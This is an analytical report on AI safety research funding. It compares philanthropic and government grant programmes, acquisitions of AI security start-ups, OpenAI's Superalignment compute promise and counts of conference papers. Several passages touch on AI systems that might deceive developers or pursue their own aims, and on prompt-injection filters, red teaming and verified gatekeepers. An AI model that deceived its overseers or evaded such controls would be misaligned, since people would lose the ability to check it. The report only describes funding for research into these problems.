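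The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the New York Times. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Those sums also cover medicine and other causes, so they don't show whether the earlier estimate of $250 million for AI safety is right. The foundation had about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, largely in shares and warrants, according to the same report. One percent of that is about as much as all five funders in the table expect to give in 2026, so the foundation's preferences could soon matter more than any other funder's.

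### The Alignment Project

The UK-led Alignment Project, which has sixteen backers, is the widest programme for foundational work. Its 60 first-round awards average about £450,000 each. In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute says it wants "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned systems". It uses "mitigations" broadly, to include research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. A researcher who classified grants by keyword would therefore wrongly count most of this fund as near-term mitigation.

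The awards lean heavily towards theory and new designs. For example, AISI describes an award to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues its own aims.

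Another award went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's alternative follows a known probability distribution, and they will test whether that makes training easier to steer, for instance towards a complex solution that is aligned instead of a simpler one that is not. If it works, any developer could use it, and it would help with more than one fault.

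Four more projects receive their money through CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes one by the statistician Bei Jiang on failures too rare for ordinary tests to reveal. An invented example shows the difficulty. If a model fails dangerously once in a million requests, 100,000 independent tests will find no failure at all with probability

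$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

A developer could see a perfect score on all those tests and still learn very little about whether the model is safe enough for hundreds of millions of users. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events.

In another Canadian project, Linglong Kong will study whether corrective training after release can be a trustworthy safety mechanism, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. This is foundational research about mitigation, and funders could use its result to decide whether mitigation or foundational research deserves more money. But each Canadian team has $165,000 for one year, with a possible second, so a team that wants the extension has reason to choose a question on which it can show progress by the following winter.

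The UK AI Security Institute has not held the second round planned for summer 2026, so theorists who expected an annual competition have had one chance to apply so far. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### Safeguarded AI and its changes of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs high-risk research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. When it began in 2024, the programme aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work in settings like an electricity grid with mathematical guarantees of safety.

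Such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as safe, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. The AI system then has to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the system meets the limit. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but checking one is easy, so a small trusted program can check it and no one has to trust the AI that found it. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that could verify its safety in this way. People still have to get the model and the statement of safety right, because the guarantee depends on both.

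In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have built specialised AI for this purpose. It would have given £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to one non-profit. ARIA had planned to run it from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, with technical milestones and light quarterly reports. Up to five teams had already received funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

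David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately. This was a reasonable response to new information, but it also shows that a few people at one funder can end a large opportunity for outside researchers in a couple of conversations, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals.

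*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that programme director Nora Ammann wrote in May 2026, moves the £18 million to the programme's tools rather than to mitigation. These tools include new mathematics for describing physical systems and a database in which AI agents can store and check proofs. Ammann calls them "long-horizon technical bets". ARIA will release the toolkit as open source or under permissive licences by default, so anyone, including competitors, can use it for free. Economic models of spillovers predict that a company would underfund this sort of project.

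ARIA has moved towards nearer-term applications. It had intended to fund work on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, but now gives priority to cybersecurity. Under the terms in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. They work in eight-week sprints, after which a separate team attacks the software. ARIA looks for groups that can iterate quickly and have a credible route to deployment.

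Dalrymple gives two reasons about time to payoff. The first is that if AI is going to change society sooner than he had thought, the programme has to make a difference sooner. The second is that work in information technology produces results faster than work in the physical world. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. So a public agency with no shareholders also shortened its horizon, but mainly because it revised its forecast of AI progress. The two causes that matter most for a company, discounting future money and capturing too little of the benefit, played no visible part.

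The new cybersecurity grants are hard to place on either side of the contrast. Proving that a firewall cannot fail in certain ways is secure-by-design work, but the project is also highly legible because it produces a tested component every eight weeks. ARIA seems to have kept the method and applied it to a problem where people can see it work.

### Schmidt Sciences and the Resolution grant

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, launched a $10 million programme for foundational research on AI safety and made 27 grants in 2025, an average of $370,000. The programme focuses on academics. Most of the foundation's AI portfolio concerns beneficial uses of AI and faster progress, so the safety programme is a minor part of its work.

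Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, a new non-profit first named Sequent, is far larger than all of this. It has a base of $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has called it the organisation's largest grant for technical safety work. Resolution plans to combine alignment theory with rigorous experiments, using AI to automate part of the theoretical work. It will spend the money on researchers, AI usage and chips, and it promises salaries well above academic and non-profit levels.

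The announced conditions for the extra $52 million are that Resolution recruits good people and has a use for more computing. The money does not depend on a certain number of papers or a higher benchmark score. Resolution also says that evidence of why alignment is hard would be a worthwhile result. A funder that insisted on visible improvements to current products would not have accepted those terms. The process was also quick, taking only six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant.

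It is less clear from the grant that Coefficient Giving is willing to wait a long time for results. Resolution believes superintelligence could arrive within the next few years and argues that theory must speed up to match. If Coefficient Giving shares that view, it may have funded the work because it now expects results soon. The grant is therefore good evidence that a large philanthropic funder will pay for research that outsiders find hard to judge and that earns the funder nothing, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would pay as much for theory with a twenty-year horizon.

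### Terms that favour quick results

Shorter programmes give researchers different incentives. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship lasts just under five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows must produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI prefers empirically grounded work, and its priorities include safety evaluation, scalable mitigations and oversight of AI agents. Fellows get a stipend, mentoring and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems.

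A theorist could write a useful paper in five months, but someone with an idea that might need three years, and might fail, would be unwise to bring it to a fellowship that short. The terms can therefore shape the research even if OpenAI rejects no theoretical proposals, since people with long projects may never apply. But a fellowship is partly a way to train and identify researchers, and a short first project serves that purpose well.

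Grants in kind have a similar effect. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. Several of the suggested topics are mitigations for models whose weights anyone can download, such as filters for hazardous training data and safety training that survives later tampering. Others are closer to basic science, including why training a model on a narrow harmful task can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. The company also welcomes proofs that some protections are impossible, but the credits pay for experiments, not a mathematician's salary. They also bring researchers to the company's product, so it captures more of the benefit than it would from a cash grant.

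Public money can come with similar demands. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) requires a clear path to impact for its *AISI Challenge Fund* grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and it expects progress updates against financial and non-financial performance metrics. The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project come from the same institute, so the difference in their terms cannot be due to one being public and the other private.

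Frontier developers also pay jointly for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists enabling independent, standardised evaluations among the fund's purposes. Shared tests help every developer, so the companies are jointly funding work with benefits that spill over to others. But the sum is tiny by their standards, and evaluations are among the kinds of safety work whose results are easier to assess.

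The OpenAI Foundation's plans are the most important evidence on this side because of the amount of money involved. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what he calls AI resilience. It chose four areas "at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact": protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba says that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem. On its website, the foundation describes the programme as support for "practical technical solutions".

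This wording fits the claim that near-term work attracts money, but the four areas do not correspond to mitigation and foundational work. Better air cleaning in buildings, for example, would protect people from a new pathogen whether or not anyone used AI to make it, and it changes nothing inside an AI system. Within model safety, Zaremba wants independent evaluation, public infrastructure for checking that deployed models are safe, and advances in alignment science, but he does not give an amount for each. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist, to its board, so theory may receive more funding in later grants than the first announcement suggests.

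OpenAI the company has committed about 133 times as much to cyberdefence as the $7.5 million it gave to the Alignment Project. *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in September 2026, describes $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical help for organisations such as water utilities and community banks. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because a discount on a company's own product costs it less than the same amount in cash and may win future customers. The larger commitment fits the prediction that a company will be most generous where it can capture part of the benefit. But OpenAI gave the smaller sum to the opposite kind of work, and argued for research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling.

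### The programmes compared

| Programme | Amount | Duration | Output or reporting | Selection | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution grant | $108M, plus $52M conditional | — | Extra money depends on hiring and computing needs | Direct talks over six weeks | Foundational: theory and rigorous experiments |
| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000 to £1M per project | — | Research plan and budget agreed before award | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, team | Mostly foundational |
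| Canadian projects within it | $165,000 a year | One year, perhaps two | — | Part of the same competition | Mostly theory and statistics |
| ARIA toolkit | Part of £59M | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Open-source tools | Computable mathematics for models and proofs | Foundational |
| ARIA machine learning (cancelled) | £18M | Start of 2026 to end of 2027 | Technical milestones, quarterly reports | Technical plan, governance and security | Foundational |
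| ARIA cybersecurity | Part of £59M | Eight-week sprints | Proved components that withstand attack | Expertise, speed, route to deployment | Secure by design, near-term |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | — | Updates against performance metrics | Path to impact, need for the money | Mixed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, credits and computing | Just under five months | Paper, benchmark or dataset | Research ability, judgement, execution | Mostly mitigation and evaluation |

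The programmes with the most money allow the most time and specify the least about results. This may have more to do with the size of the grants than with the type of research. A funder giving $100 million can investigate the recipient closely and talk to its staff every month, while someone running a fellowship for dozens of strangers needs a simple way to tell whether each of them did some work. Requirements for easily checked results would still disadvantage foundational research if most theorists depend on small grants, as academics in the Alignment Project and the Schmidt programme largely do.

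Even the foundational programmes favour research that outsiders can follow. The Alignment Project scored proposals for feasibility and "actionability" as well as innovation, and AISI helped shortlisted teams explain more clearly how their work would lead to safer AI. A proposal in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems in general, could be excellent and still score badly on actionability. Public funders have good reasons to consider actionability, since they have to justify their spending. It is not known how many such proposals were rejected for this reason.

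### How far one grant changes the picture

Before the Resolution grant, the Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and the Schmidt programme together provided about $125 million for foundational work, at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. That figure overstates the funding because it includes ARIA's near-term applications and counts some money twice, as ARIA and Schmidt Sciences also back the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's decision to grant Resolution $160 million raises the total to $285 million and accounts for 56 percent of it. If Resolution receives only the base amount, the share is 46 percent.

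A single decision could therefore have made any 2025 conclusion about grant-makers' neglect of theory look wrong. A trend toward funding theory that depends on one grant can also end with that grant. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, and Resolution's base award is 61 times that average. The award shows what the largest funder will do for a team it strongly believes in, but little about how a typical theorist fares.

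The grant is also less dominant within Coefficient Giving's whole budget. The full $160 million is 16 percent of the $1 billion that it may give in 2026, but grants of this size usually cover several years. If the money lasted three years, Resolution would get between $36 million and $53 million a year, or roughly 4 to 5 percent of that budget. These percentages do not measure how much of Coefficient Giving's funding is foundational, because its other grants may also fund theory and its total includes a lot of policy and training work.

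Resolution will depend on Coefficient Giving alone at first. It hopes to attract a mix of funders after it has demonstrated success with partly automated theory and experiments. Coefficient Giving accepted the risk of funding work that nobody could yet measure, but later funders may want visible results, so how easily they can judge the work could still affect how large the organisation becomes. Resolution names the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public as possible sources of much more philanthropy, but neither has committed to funding theory.

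FAR.AI, another non-profit research group, draws on a wider range of funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it lists five principal supporters for commitments made in 2025, and says that diverse funding will help it survive changes in funding conditions. The money supports policy work, fellowships and events as well as technical research. An organisation that does several kinds of work may find it easier to attract several funders than one that mainly offers theory, though two organisations are far too few to establish that. Coefficient Giving is also on FAR.AI's list, so FAR.AI would still be affected if that funder changed its mind.

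The Alignment Project's many backers did not secure it a second round either. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money and no other company's contribution appears to have been decisive, but the programme depended on one government institute to run it. Theoretical work relies on few administrators as well as few donors.

### What rejected applications show

The Alignment Project's first round drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and AISI funded about 7.5 percent of the applications. That low rate is weak evidence that hundreds of good projects went without money, because the call explicitly invited people who were only beginning to explore alignment, and a generous fund open to every discipline will attract researchers whose work has little to do with alignment.

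The early screening does little to help tell them apart. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and the published timetable allowed seven days between the deadline and the results. If AISI kept to it, staff sorted more than 800 entries in a week. That is enough time to remove irrelevant entries but not to judge unfamiliar mathematics with confidence, so some of the roughly 700 rejected at this stage may have been better than they looked.

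The 41 shortlisted but unfunded projects are a better guide to unmet demand. Funding all of them at the average award of £450,000 would have cost about £18.5 million ($25 million), less than a quarter of Resolution's base grant. Expert reviewers presumably found flaws in some of the 41, so the shortage among fully assessed projects is probably smaller. Good theorists outside Resolution may have gone unfunded even though philanthropy as a whole had ample money for them. Resolution has a small budget for grants to others, which could support a few of them.

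Competition is heavy for mitigation and evaluation grants as well as for theory grants. The AI Safety Fund chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals. Comparing equally rated mitigation and foundational projects would require reviewers' scores from a programme that funds both. The Alignment Project could supply scores for its 101 full applications, but it sought mostly foundational work, so those scores would mainly show which theories its reviewers preferred.

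## What private investment and company budgets show

Since 2024, large technology companies have bought several start-ups whose products test or filter other organisations' AI systems. The four best-documented purchases together cost about $1.2 billion. Investors have put more than twice that into one start-up, Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superhuman AI. Private money therefore reaches long-term projects labelled as safety work, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it pays for safety research. Frontier developers' budgets would be better evidence, but the developers do not publish them.

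### Security companies buy filters and tests

Lakera, a start-up founded in 2021, is typical of the companies that found buyers. According to ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle*, its two main products are Lakera Red, which examines a customer's AI system for weaknesses before release, and Lakera Guard, which screens what passes through the system once it is running. Robust Intelligence, which Cisco bought, sold a similar pair. Cisco lists them as automated red teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on a system to find its faults, and an "AI Firewall". The firewall checks everything that goes into or comes out of a model, according to CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*.

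The others offer similar products. According to SecurityWeek's *F5 to Acquire CalypsoAI for $180 Million*, CalypsoAI tests systems, blocks prompt injection and looks for leaks of sensitive data. Prompt Security protects companies whose staff use risky AI applications. Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's technology into a product that, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*, scans models for threats and protects them in use, among other functions. Promptfoo concentrates on testing, and OpenAI (2026) plans to build it into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents.

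| Company bought | Buyer | Date | Price | What the product does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed by 24 September 2024 | Undisclosed | Testing and filtering |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5M | Scanning, testing and filtering |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Completed 5 September 2025 | About $180M | Protection for staff who use AI |
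| CalypsoAI | F5 | Announced 11 September 2025 | $180M | Testing, filtering and leak detection |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in late 2025 | About $190M, net cash | Testing and filtering |
| Cyata | Check Point | Announced 12 February 2026 | Undisclosed | Finding and controlling AI agents |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026 | Undisclosed | Testing during development |
| Koi | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 14 April 2026 | — | Protection for coding agents and similar tools |

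Almost all of this is mitigation. Customers can see it working, or at least think they can, and the vendor captures much of the benefit because each customer pays for its own protection. Private investment in such work fits the economic models.

The 2026 acquisitions mostly concern AI agents. Check Point (2026) bought Cyata to find and control the AI agents inside a company, and Palo Alto Networks (2026) bought Koi to protect computers on which staff run coding agents. Palo Alto Networks also bought Portkey that year to secure AI agents. Some of these controls, such as denying an agent permission to send money, may be closer to secure design than a filter is. Companies that already use agents may therefore pay for some secure-by-design measures when a vendor can package them as a product.

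A high price does not prove that a product works. ITPro repeats a claim that Lakera detects over 98 percent of attacks. Suppose that is correct and an attacker tries 100 different attacks, each with an independent 2 percent chance of getting past. At least one succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

Real attacks are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Buying such products may still be sensible, since stopping most attacks is useful.

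### What the prices include

Press estimates of these deals have tended to exceed the prices companies later disclosed. SecurityWeek reported about $300 million for Lakera, and Check Point later disclosed about $190 million. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited an estimate of $250 million to $300 million. A month later, *SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance* (2025) gave about $180 million, based on the company's regulatory filing. CTech reported $700 million for Protect AI.

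Part of the gap comes from different definitions of price. Palo Alto Networks reports in its annual accounts a purchase price of $634.5 million, plus $79.4 million in share awards that Protect AI's staff will earn by staying. Together these come to $714 million, close to the press figure. Check Point's number is net cash, which normally excludes cash the acquired company already held. On that basis Protect AI cost only about $557 million. Such differences can change totals for the sector by a fifth or more, even before undisclosed prices are estimated. Channel Futures' *Cisco Acquiring Robust Intelligence for Enhanced AI Security* notes that Cisco would not disclose its price. The $500 million in Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* is an estimate, and the same table lists Lakera at $300 million.

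In its accounts, Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million, or 11 percent of the purchase price. It recorded another $515.8 million, or 81 percent, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any separate asset. The company attributes this goodwill mainly to Protect AI's staff and to the gains it expects from combining the technology with its own products.

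That split is weak evidence about AI safety, because Palo Alto Networks' earlier purchases of ordinary security companies had similar splits. Technology made up 14 percent of the price of one, 18 percent of another and 29 percent of a third. Palo Alto Networks also assigns a useful life of five years to the technology from all of these companies, including Protect AI, so the figure looks more like its usual accounting practice than a forecast that this kind of mitigation will soon be obsolete.

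The sales show that mitigation can pay off reasonably fast for the venture investors who backed these start-ups. F5 says that CalypsoAI, founded in 2018, had raised more than $40 million, so its $180 million price was at most four and a half times the money invested. Prompt Security sold for a higher multiple. SiliconANGLE put its estimated price at more than ten times what it had raised, so it had raised less than $30 million, and even the lower actual price was at least six times the amount raised. Promptfoo had raised over $23 million, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that it was valued at $86 million in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the purchase.

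These multiples come from start-ups that found a buyer. Start-ups that closed, or sold for less than they had raised, seldom announce it, so the average return on AI security must be lower than these examples suggest. The evidence on alignment theory has the same problem, since a start-up that tried to sell it and failed would be even harder to find.

Customers have kept buying AI security products after at least one of the deals. CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* reports that SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security had tripled by July 2026, with Prompt Security among the fastest-growing parts. That revenue may have started from a small base, but its growth suggests that demand extends beyond the acquirers to customers.

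Probably none of this money would otherwise have gone to foundational work. F5, which sells tools for delivering and protecting applications, would probably have bought another security company or kept the cash if it had not bought CalypsoAI. But the purchases could take people away from foundational work. Check Point planned to build a research centre around Lakera, whose founders had worked on AI at Google and Meta, and Cisco put Robust Intelligence at the core of a new AI group. Some of the people at these companies could have worked on the theory of why models fail, while others are security engineers who would never have considered it. Purchase prices don't show how many people are in each group.

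### Goodfire and Safe Superintelligence

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, is the clearest example of venture investment in interpretability. It raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, the last at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic invested in the second round, so at least one frontier developer was willing to fund interpretability work outside its own company.

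The $207 million raised by Goodfire, an interpretability company, is about twice the combined total raised by CalypsoAI, Prompt Security and Promptfoo, three successful sellers of filters and tests. Comparing funds raised is fairer than comparing Goodfire's funding with the other companies' purchase prices, because money from new shares goes to the company, which can spend it on research. Most of the $180 million F5 paid for CalypsoAI went to its previous owners.

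Goodfire's investors, though, are funding a commercial business rather than a public good. The company sells tools and expertise that help customers debug models and change their behavior, and it works with life scientists to find out what models trained on biological data have learned. A drug company might pay for a new disease marker even if it has no interest in alignment. Goodfire can get around the spillover problem by keeping its best tools private and charging for results. This business model also gives it a reason to choose questions that customers will pay to have answered. An explanation of how a model could come to deceive its developers might be very valuable to society but have few buyers this year.

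Safe Superintelligence is far larger and harder to classify. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and a reported $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The founders said their first product would be safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that they would work on nothing else until it was built. They said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

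Investors evidently will wait a long time for a return if the possible reward is large enough and they can own it. Safe Superintelligence's investors accepted such a wait in exchange for a claim on the whole profit from a system that might transform the economy. Similarly, the company in the earlier illustration would have paid for the eight-year project if it had captured the whole benefit.

But the investors may be paying for capability. The founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and treated the two as one technical problem. An investor who cared nothing about safety could still back a famous researcher's attempt to build the most powerful AI. Alphabet and Nvidia, which both invested, also had another reason, since both supply the kind of chips that such a company needs in large numbers.

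Without a published budget, an analyst has to guess how much of the $3 billion counts as foundational safety work. A tenth would be $300 million, more than everything Goodfire has raised, while one percent would be $30 million, less than CalypsoAI raised. The same problem is larger for Anthropic, which calls itself an AI safety company and has raised tens of billions of dollars, most of which must pay for building and running its models. Any total for "AI safety investment" based on what companies call themselves will depend almost entirely on whether it includes these two companies.

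### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers at a frontier developer need computing power as much as salaries. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's topics included how weak supervisors can train stronger models and how to automate interpretability, so the promise was a large public commitment to mostly foundational work.

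Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had come second to attractive products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise was vague. It could mean that OpenAI would reserve a fifth of its existing machines for the team throughout the four years. It could also mean that the team had a fixed amount of computing power to use over that time, with nothing guaranteed in any particular year, in which case OpenAI might not yet have broken its word after ten months. The promise was also tied to what the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 a few years later, keeping the promise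 in full would take 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total.

Even on the generous reading, repeated refusals are evidence about priorities, because managers must have preferred other uses for the machines. However, Leike's complaint was about products, and he did not say that OpenAI had moved his computing power to filters or safety training. The episode is therefore better evidence that companies put revenue ahead of safety than that they prefer mitigation to foundational work. The two could still be connected, because a company short of machines has an immediate reason to do the safety training that a product needs before release, while it can delay research on controlling future systems without customers noticing.

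Some of the work continued after the team ended. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks to lead research on similar problems, and Sutskever soon raised $1 billion for his new company. Competition for well-known researchers gives them some protection when an employer loses interest. It protects junior researchers with unproven ideas less, because they cannot credibly threaten to leave and raise money for their own company.

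### What developers disclose about safety budgets

No frontier developer publishes a breakdown of its safety spending, let alone one that separates mitigation from foundational work. The available numbers are mostly headcounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had fallen from about 30 to 16. Google DeepMind's team working on the same subject wrote that month that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024, nearly doubling in size overall.

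Little can be concluded from either figure. Kokotajlo's is one former employee's estimate, and people who leave over safety may define safety work differently from those who stay. DeepMind's growth rates come without the team's starting size or the company's overall growth, so the team's share of staff could have fallen even as the team doubled. Both groups also did several kinds of work, and the figures don't separate people who test models for dangerous abilities from people who study the mathematics of oversight.

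Company accounts do not show how much is spent on AI safety research. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, itemises what it paid for Protect AI but reports its research and development spending for the year as a single sum of $1.98 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which both train frontier models, give no separate figure for safety research. American accounting rules require companies to state how much they spend on research, but not what it was for. If OpenAI or Anthropic lists its shares, investors will learn much more about its costs but may still not learn what it spends on safety research.

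Outside rankings rely on what companies publish or agree to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released an AI Safety Index in July 2025 in which a panel of experts graded seven companies based on published documents and a questionnaire. A company can earn a better grade by publishing good research or a detailed policy, but the grades don't measure spending, so a company with a small, well-documented programme could score higher than one with a large secret programme.

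To disclose more, companies would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. A finance department could put the cost of RLHF under either safety or product development. Filters cost money every time somebody uses the product. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year running its models, and a filter adds 1 percent, or $100 million a year. That is nearly as much as the $108 million base of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, and the grant will probably cover several years. The filter would dominate the safety budget without paying for any researchers, and its share would rise with sales even if the company cared about theory as much as before. To make research priorities comparable, developers would have to report the staff and computing power they give to research separately from the cost of running safeguards.

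## What publication counts show

Safety research makes up a fast-growing part of the papers at the main machine-learning conferences. How much of it is foundational depends largely on whether interpretability is included, so both sides of the argument about mitigation can cite the same figures in support. The counts show a clearer difference by measurability, with researchers publishing a lot of work that they can score automatically on a model and much less on pure theory or on how AI products affect their users.

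### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers build their careers largely on conference papers, above all at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A count from July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers these three conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety research, and then sorted those by subfield.

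Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. That is a 25-fold increase, but 2019 had only nine safety papers. Measured from 2020, which had 26, the increase is about 12-fold. The sharpest jump came between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.2 percent.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) ran a similar count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including ones on language processing and AI ethics. The safety share in 2025 was 6.4 percent, close to the July count's 6.1 percent for that year. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, so they could share the same mistakes.

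| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training, such as RLHF | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs built to fool a model) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| All others | 240 | 200 |
| Total | 2,328 | 2,182 |

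### What share is foundational

If only agent foundations counts as foundational, the foundational share is 1.2 percent in the July count. Adding scalable oversight raises it to 8.2 percent, and adding interpretability raises it to 36 percent. The same steps in Silva's data give 1.7, 6.9 and 42 percent. None of these figures is the correct one, because many interpretability papers aim at practical monitors and some robustness papers prove mathematical guarantees.

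Even the direction of change depends on how papers are classified. In the July count, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtook it in 2023, which looks like a move from fixing models towards understanding them. Silva reports nearly the opposite, a shift from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. This is probably because Silva classifies the robustness of narrow image classifiers as reliability, which removes many of the early papers that dominate the July count. Silva also includes language-processing conferences, where research on attacking chatbots may be more common.

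Some papers are also in the wrong class. Silva had a second model repeat the work on a sample of papers. On whether safety or ethics was a central enough aim for a paper to stay in the count, the two models agreed 85 percent of the time. But both accepted most papers, so they would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

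Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Silva reports a kappa of 0.46, which means the models' agreement was slightly less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72 percent of papers. Another statistic, which works better when one answer dominates, is higher, at 0.79. Errors on this scale would hardly affect the results for interpretability, but a dozen misclassified papers would change the July total for agent foundations by almost half.

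Theory also tends to appear in venues that neither count covers, including journals, workshops, preprints, blog posts and specialist meetings such as the Conference on Learning Theory. If one in ten agent-foundations papers reached the three big conferences, compared with half of all other safety papers, the subfield's real share would be about 5.5 percent instead of 1.2. Under Silva's scheme, learning theory also counts as general machine learning unless the paper has a safety focus, so a paper proving a theorem about generalisation without that focus would be left out even if the theorem later proved useful for safety.

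### Who pays for the papers

The July count included a second search, which checked the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the organisations and funders behind them. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, in eight.

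Coefficient Giving therefore dominates the acknowledgements, as it does the grant totals, but 120 papers are only about 5 percent of the sample. The share of safety papers with a visible tie to any of the specialist organisations or funders has also fallen, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that the search could retrieve for 2026. Most of the growth has come from researchers with no such tie.

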